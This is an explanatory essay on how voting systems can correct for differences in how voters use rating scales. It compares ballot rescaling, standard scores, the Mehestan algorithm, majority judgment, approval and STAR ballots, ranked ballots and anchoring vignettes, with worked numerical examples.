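Recounting the Paris wine scores with standardised marks and with ranks gave different winners. Reformers have proposed both methods for elections, along with medians, approval ballots, runoffs and clearer instructions. Each reduces some differences in how voters use the scale, but most also discard information about how strongly voters feel.

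### Rescaling each ballot

The simplest correction stretches every ballot until it fills the scale. Menton, in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives a formula for this. If a voter's highest score is *m* and her lowest is *n*, on a scale from 0 to *k*, officials replace each score *s* with

*k* × (*s* − *n*) / (*m* − *n*)

On a scale from 0 to 10, each ballot can be rescaled so that the voter's highest score becomes 10 and her lowest becomes 0. Scores of 10, 7 and 6 then become 10, 2.5 and 0, while 6, 5 and 4 become 10, 5 and 0. A voter who gives every candidate the same score has expressed no preference, so officials leave out her ballot.

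Rescaling each ballot to run from 0 to 10 removes both the shift and the stretch. If a voter writes *s* = *a* + *b*·*u*, subtracting her lowest score removes the shift *a*, and dividing by her range removes the stretch *b*. If the 55 supporters of X halve their gaps and write 6.5 and 4.5, rescaling turns these scores into 10 and 0. The other 45 voters' scores of 4 and 8 become 0 and 10, so X wins by 550 to 450.

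Rescaling cannot recover distinctions that a voter's scores leave out. Suppose a voter thinks three candidates deserve 8, 7 and 4, but moves each score halfway toward 5 and rounds the results, 6.5, 6 and 4.5, to 7, 6 and 5. Rescaling turns these into 10, 5 and 0, whereas rescaling the scores she had in mind would have given 10, 7.5 and 0.

The main drawback of rescaling is that mild and strong preferences count the same. With two candidates, a rescaled election is an ordinary majority vote, so 55 voters who barely care beat 45 who care a great deal. With more candidates, a ballot still shows the relative strength of a voter's own preferences, but not how strong they are compared with other voters'.

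Economists call the same operation on people's real preferences relative utilitarianism. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) defines it as ranking options by the sum of people's utilities, with each person's utilities running from 0 for her worst option to 1 for her best. Someone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists six earlier works that derive the rule from general principles. The rule treats everyone's best and worst options as equally far apart, which is doubtful as a claim about feelings but easier to defend as a rule of fairness, because every voter gets the same amount of influence to spread over the candidates.

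As Arrow's example with three voters showed, the amount each voter has left for a particular contest depends on who else is running. Menton's example has 15 voters, who score three candidates from 0 to 2:

| Candidate | First 7 voters | Next 4 voters | Last 4 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Every ballot already uses the full scale, so rescaling changes nothing and A wins. If C withdraws, the highest remaining score on the last four ballots is B's 1, which rescaling raises to 2. B then beats A by 16 to 14, although C was in last place and no voter changed their mind about A or B. Without rescaling, A would still win by 14 to 12.

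A candidate whom only one community detests could have the same effect. Suppose V joins the 55/45 election after attacking the 55's community. The 55 score X, Y and V at 8, 4 and 0, which rescaling turns into 10, 5 and 0. The 45 score them at 4, 8 and 4, which become 0, 10 and 0. Y now wins by 725 to 550, because the 55 use half of their scale to separate Y from V, who had no chance of winning. Plain totals would have elected X by 620 to 580 with or without V.

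*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a related measure that sets each person's 0 and 1 after excluding any option that everyone finds worse than one particular alternative. This would exclude V, because all 100 voters prefer Y, but not C, who is the favourite of four voters. In a large electorate it would exclude few candidates, because almost every candidate is somebody's favourite.

Menton sees a benefit in this sensitivity. In general, it is very hard for a dishonest organiser to compute which candidates to add or remove to fix the result. This gives little protection in an ordinary election, however. Ten candidates allow only about a thousand possible lists, and an organiser with a good forecast of the ballots could check them all by computer.

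### Standard scores

The political scientist Samuel Merrill proposed another way of adjusting ballots in a 1988 book excerpted in Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System*. Voters rate the candidates from 0 to 100, and officials then standardise each voter's ratings, as in the wine recounts. With two candidates, every voter who has a preference gets a 1 and a −1, so shift and stretch disappear and X wins the 55/45 election.

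Merrill also wanted to discourage exaggeration. He considers a voter who values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0 and thinks every pair is equally likely to be in a close race. On an ordinary score ballot, she does best by scoring them 100, 100, 0 and 0. If ballots are converted to standard scores, the honest ballot works better for her, because its middle ratings lower the standard deviation and so widen all the gaps between her converted scores. If some races are more likely to be close than others, her best ballot still uses the whole scale but may not match her honest ratings exactly.

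The drawback of standard scores is that a voter's influence depends on the pattern of her scores. With ten candidates, a voter who gives one a 10 and the rest a 0 has a standard deviation of 3, so her favourite is 3.3 units ahead of each rival. A voter who gives five candidates a 10 and five a 0 has a standard deviation of 5, and the gap is only 2 units. If people in one community tend to back a single candidate and people in another tend to like half the field, the first group gains influence. Standard scores also fail in Menton's example, where A wins with C on the ballot and B wins without C.

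Merrill recommended his system only for voters who know some mathematics. Accurate Democracy suggests an interactive ballot that shows a voter her own ratings beside the converted ones.

### When voters score different candidates

Both methods adjust each ballot by itself, which causes trouble when voters leave different candidates blank. Suppose all the voters agree that four candidates, P, Q, R and S, are worth 2, 4, 6 and 10. They all score honestly, but half of them leave S blank and the other half leave R blank.

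| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, as written | 2 | 4 | 6 | (blank) |
| Second half, as written | 2 | 4 | (blank) | 10 |
| First half, rescaled | 0 | 5 | 10 | (blank) |
| Second half, rescaled | 0 | 2.5 | (blank) | 10 |
| Average of the rescaled scores | 0 | 3.75 | 10 | 10 |

R ties with S because R was the best option that the first half scored, even though everyone thinks S is much better. The raw scores would have ranked them correctly here, but only because these voters all use the scale the same way.

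Scientific conferences have run into similar trouble. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012. He tried adjusting scores for reviewers' habits and "generally found it significantly harmful". One likely reason is that each reviewer scores too few papers to tell a harsh reviewer from one who received weak papers.

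Allouah and colleagues designed an algorithm called Mehestan that uses the options voters have in common to find a shared scale. In the example above, it would work as follows:

1. It rescales each ballot to run from 0 to 1. The first half's scores for P, Q and R become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second half's scores for P, Q and S become 0, 0.25 and 1.
2. It compares the gaps between options that two voters have both scored. The gap between P and Q is 0.5 on the first half's ballots and 0.25 on the second half's. Compared with a second-half voter, a first-half ballot should shrink by half. Compared with a first-half voter, a second-half ballot should double. Voters in the same half call for no change. The algorithm averages these comparisons for each voter, which multiplies the first half's scores by 0.75 and the second half's by 1.5.
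3. It looks for a shift in the same way, moving a ballot up or down if its scores for the shared options are higher or lower than other people's. Here P is now 0 and Q is 0.375 on every ballot, so nothing moves.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each option with a modified median. P gets 0, Q gets 0.375, R gets 0.75 and S gets 1.5.

S is now correctly twice as far above P as R is. The algorithm also limits how far any one voter can move an option's final score, which protects against dishonest scoring but requires more voters. If the limit is 0.1, the algorithm is guaranteed to give the right result in this example once more than 1,280 people have scored each option, according to the researchers' formula.

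Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 options. Mehestan recovered the voters' shared preferences when they scored enough options, while the simpler method of rescaling each ballot and taking medians did not. The simpler method did better when voters scored very few options, because too few of them had scored the same ones.

The guarantee covers only voters who agree about the options and differ in how they use the scale, but voters in an election also disagree about the options. If one community sees little difference between P and Q because it dislikes both, Mehestan would widen that community's other gaps, as if the small one came partly from narrow use of the scale. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm with the same protection could always recover a preference that only a majority shares.

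Mehestan would also require a lot of computation. A city with 100,000 voters has about five billion pairs of voters to compare, and nobody could check the count by hand. The method makes more sense for rating thousands of videos or scientific papers than for choosing among eight candidates, where a quorum can deal with most of the damage from blanks.

### Medians and worded grades

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), Balinski and Laraki propose a method they call majority judgment. Voters grade each candidate in words instead of numbers, for instance from "Exceptional" to "Incompetent", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, rather than the one with the highest total. If there is an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts. To break a tie, the method removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the medians again.

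In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki observe that we can average temperatures because each degree is the same size. Doctors measure pain from 0 to 10, with a description for each number, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, so an average of pain scores means little. Balinski and Laraki think score ballots have a bigger problem than pain scales, because their numbers have no descriptions. Words can give grades a shared meaning, as school marks and diving points have for the people who use them. The median of those grades depends only on their order, not on the distances between them.

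Ranking candidates by their median score avoids one problem with totals. Under the shared curve described earlier, which counts each point of feeling above 5 as half a point, X lost on the total. The curve lowers X's median from 9 to 7 and leaves Y's at 5, so X wins on the median with or without the curve. Balinski and Laraki proved that, among rules that meet some basic conditions, only those that always pick the grade at a fixed place in the order, such as the middle one, are immune to such curves.

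The median also picks the right winner in the 55/45 election when the 55 halve their gaps, since X's median is 6.5 and Y's is 4.5. Exaggerating is also less useful, because a voter who has already graded a candidate above the median can't raise the median by grading her higher.

But a shift, which usually cancels out of a total, can change a median. Suppose three voters give X and Y these scores:

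| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 2 | 4 |
| Second voter | 5 | 7 |
| Third voter | 6 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Median if the first voter adds 2 to both scores | 5 | 6 |

X wins on medians at first, but Y wins if the first voter raises both candidates' grades by the same amount. Y leads by one point on the total in either case. The result is the same if each of the three voters stands for a third of a large electorate, so a community's habit of giving high grades could decide the election. Replacing totals with medians therefore makes differences in acquiescence matter more.

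Choosing the winner by median score can also elect a candidate when nearly every voter prefers another. Suppose 49 voters score X at 10 and Y at 7, another 49 score X at 4 and Y at 0, and one voter scores X at 5 and Y at 6. The medians are 5 for X and 6 for Y, so Y wins, though 98 of the 99 voters prefer X.

Balinski and Laraki accept that the method requires a common language. They proved that if every voter may relabel the grades in their own way, no rule meeting their conditions can be relied on to give the same order of candidates. An electorate with several cultures may not have a common language. Balinski and Laraki leave open how to create one, but suggest that a country might use its school marks, which would suit voters who went to school there better than those who immigrated as adults.

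Worded grades also need translating. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which people put numbers on the strength of phrases. "Good" and "very good" received 74 and 87 in English, while the equivalent Japanese phrases received 91 and 101. A voter who felt a candidate was worth 80 could reasonably choose "good" in English, but the Japanese word would be too strong. On a ballot printed in both languages, candidates popular with Japanese speakers would tend to get lower grades.

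Judges may also avoid some of the verbal grades. At a wine competition in the Bordeaux region in 2006, 60 judges tried a five-grade version of the method on 1,247 wines, and 97% of the grades they gave were among the same three. One evaluator wanted a longer scale.

### Approval ballots and runoffs

Approval ballots remove one effect of differences in stretch, because everyone who approves X and not Y moves the margin between them by one vote. Voters can still differ in the standard a candidate has to meet. As in the example of the 55 voters who added a point, a slightly more generous standard can lead a whole camp to approve both candidates and lose its influence on the margin between them. The ballot also does not record any differences a voter sees among the candidates they approve.

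Balinski and Laraki argue that one person's tick may mean something different from another's, because voters have to supply their own question. They cite national polls from March 2007, a month before the French presidential election, in which 60% said François Bayrou would make a good president, 59% said so of Nicolas Sarkozy and 49% of Ségolène Royal. The order reversed when people were asked whether they wished each candidate to win, with 28% saying yes for Bayrou, 30% for Sarkozy and 36% for Royal. If voters in one community tend to approve anyone who would do the job well and voters in another approve only those they want to win, the count combines answers to two different questions. Printing a question on the ballot would reduce this confusion, though the question would also have to be translated.

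In the final round of STAR voting, each ballot counts as one vote for whichever of the two highest-scoring candidates it rates higher. In the 55/45 election, both candidates reach the final and X wins by 55 votes to 45, no matter how narrowly X's supporters score X above the other candidate. Strength of preference does not count in the final, but it can still help a candidate get there.

Response styles can affect who reaches the final, however. Suppose there is a third candidate, Z, who is similar to Y:

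| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 55 feel | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| What the 45 feel | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Totals if everyone reports exactly | 620 | 580 | 535 |
| Totals if the 55 halve every distance from 5 | 537.5 | 607.5 | 562.5 |

With exact scores, X and Y reach the final and X wins. If the 55% of voters who favour X halve their distances, Y and Z reach the final instead and X is eliminated in the first stage. STAR also uses a short scale, from 0 to 5, so a voter who squeezes her scores together is more likely to give both finalists the same score, in which case her ballot counts for neither of them in the final.

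### Ranking instead of rating

A ranked ballot removes the effect of scoring every candidate higher or lower, of using a wider or narrower range of scores, and of any other difference in scale use that leaves a voter's order of candidates unchanged. Voters' habits can still affect the result if the rules let them stop ranking early or give two candidates the same rank, since some voters may make finer distinctions than others. A ranked ballot also doesn't record how strong preferences are. Balinski and Laraki point out that one voter may admire her second choice while another can hardly stand his.

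Using ranks can also make the result depend on a losing candidate, as rescaling does. For years, figure skating judges gave marks, but officials used them only to work out each judge's ranking of the skaters. At the men's European championship in 1997, Viacheslav Zagorodniuk was second and Philippe Candeloro third before Andrejs Vlascenko skated. Vlascenko finished sixth, yet his performance moved Candeloro ahead of Zagorodniuk. The skating union changed how it combined the ranks in 1998, and after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics it replaced them with averaged marks.

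The best evidence comparing ranking and rating across cultures comes from Harzing and colleagues, who surveyed students in 16 countries. In the first study, 1,965 undergraduates rated the importance of 18 features of an ideal job, such as high earnings, on five-point scales. In the second, 1,714 MBA students rated 29 such features on seven-point scales. They also read short accounts of problems at work and ranked the best three of seven solutions to each.

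Use of the midpoint fell from 21.2% of answers on the five-point scale to 13.2% on the seven-point scale, and use of the end points fell from 28.2% to 23.2%. Some reduction was to be expected, because someone choosing at random would pick the midpoint 20% of the time on the shorter scale and 14% on the longer one. But the countries also became more alike in how they used the scale. A statistic that compares variation between countries with variation within them fell from 6.8 to 2.1 for the midpoint and from 11.0 to 6.3 for the end points. It fell less for the tendency to give high ratings, from 15.4 to 11.1. The two groups of students differed in age and experience, which may explain part of the change.

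Ranking removed the response styles because everybody had to name one first, one second and one third choice. To see whether the rankings were more accurate than the ratings, Harzing and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their answers. Britain, Ireland, Canada and the United States were close together in the rankings, as earlier research on culture would suggest. In the ratings these four were scattered, and the United States was nearest to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Some of the difference may be due to the subject matter, since the students ranked solutions to problems but rated features of jobs.

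Ranking was also less sensitive to language. Having the students answer in English instead of their own languages significantly reduced the differences between countries for about 70% of the rated items but only 25% of the ranked ones. This is a good argument for using ranked ballots in a multilingual electorate.

Scores from people with different scoring habits can still contain more information than a ranking. Wang and Shah showed this with two reviewers who are each randomly assigned a different paper to score. A ranking is useless here because neither reviewer has compared the two papers.

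Suppose the papers are worth 0.2 and 0.8, and one reviewer reports the exact value while the other adds 1. The generous reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so choosing it is right only half the time. But we can tell which paper is better from the gap between the scores. If the generous reviewer has the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, a gap of 1.6. If she has the worse one, they are 1.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.4.

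Wang and Shah's rule therefore chooses the paper with the higher score at random, with a probability that rises with the gap *g*. One version uses

½ × (1 + *g* / (1 + *g*))

The rule picks the higher-scored paper 81% of the time when the gap is 1.6 and 64% of the time when it is 0.4. In this example, it picks the better paper 58% of the time. Wang and Shah proved that the rule always beats guessing, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. No rule without a random element has this guarantee, and averages and medians lack it however many reviewers there are. An extended version, for ranking many papers when each reviewer scores two, beats every method that uses only the reviewers' rankings.

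This proof settles a question of principle, but it doesn't offer a way to count votes. It assumes that one paper really is better and that reviewers are assigned to papers at random. Voters disagree about the candidates and choose whom to score, and few would accept a count that sometimes elects the lower-scoring candidate at random. The rule also performs poorly when both reviewers use the scale the same way. Choosing the higher score is then always right, but in Wang and Shah's simulations this version of the rule made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing.

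Ballots could also ask for both scores and rankings. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (2023) describes a procedure in which reviewers score research proposals and then rank their favourites, so that the ranks can separate proposals with equal scores. On a ballot, the rankings would reveal some of the preferences of voters who give candidates similar scores, though voting would take longer.

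### Instructions and labels

Officials could keep adding up the raw scores and try to change how voters fill in the ballot. If everyone followed Smith's advice to use the whole scale, the effect would be almost the same as rescaling the scores.

The advice can create a difference that was not there before if only some voters follow it. Suppose everyone in the 55/45 election would give their favorite 8 and the other candidate 4, so X would win. An information campaign then persuades all of the 45 to write 10 and 0 but only half of the 55. X's supporters now put X ahead by 385 points, but Y's supporters put Y ahead by 450, so Y wins. Officials would need to make sure the advice reached every community about equally well, including those that speak other languages.

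A score ballot could ask voters to mark the best and worst candidates first, which would fix the two ends of the scale before any habit of giving moderate scores could affect them. Harzing and colleagues recommend that researchers try a similar procedure from marketing studies, in which people first pick out the most and least important items and then rate the rest. The procedure made people less likely to crowd their answers at one end of the scale and more likely to distinguish between items.

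Labels at the ends of the scale can refer to the candidates ("the best on this ballot") or to an outside standard ("the best mayor you can imagine"). The first kind encourages voters to use the whole scale, but their scores will depend on who is running, as in Menton's example. The second kind avoids this, but voters who save the top score for an ideal mayor will leave narrower gaps between candidates than other voters do. Officials also have to choose the scale's numbers, since negative numbers changed how people in Germany and France rated politicians.

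Findings are mixed on whether longer rating scales make groups' answers more alike. Harzing and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which Hispanic respondents' tendency to give extreme answers disappeared on ten-point scales, but Cerda and Basar found a gap between Hispanic and other Americans only on the ten-point scale.

### Imaginary candidates on the ballot

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to correct for differences in how people use rating scales, and in principle a ballot could include them. Each voter would score two imaginary politicians as well as the real candidates. Officials would use the scores for the imaginary politicians to work out how that voter uses the scale, then adjust her scores for the real candidates.

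A voter who understood the correction could easily exploit it. Suppose voters on average give the two imaginary politicians 7 and 3. If she gives them 5.5 and 4.5, her gap is a quarter of the average, so officials would calculate her stretch as 0.25 and multiply all her gaps by four. If she scored two real candidates 8 and 4, the gap between them would count as 16 points, more than the whole scale allows. Survey respondents have nothing to gain from answering this way, but a voter would gain influence, and parties could tell their supporters exactly what to write. Voters who rated the imaginary politicians honestly would lose influence, including those the correction was meant to help.

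Officials could limit the multiplier, but parties would then advise supporters to aim for the limit. Rescaling every ballot by its own highest and lowest scores is safer, because nobody can gain more than the full scale. Allouah and colleagues note a related weakness in methods that use a chosen set of reference options to put everyone on one scale. The results often change abruptly when the set of options or voters changes, so a single voter can have a large effect.

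Voters would also all have to understand the imaginary politicians in the same way. Any description detailed enough to score would probably remind some voters of a real party, and they would then be scoring that party.
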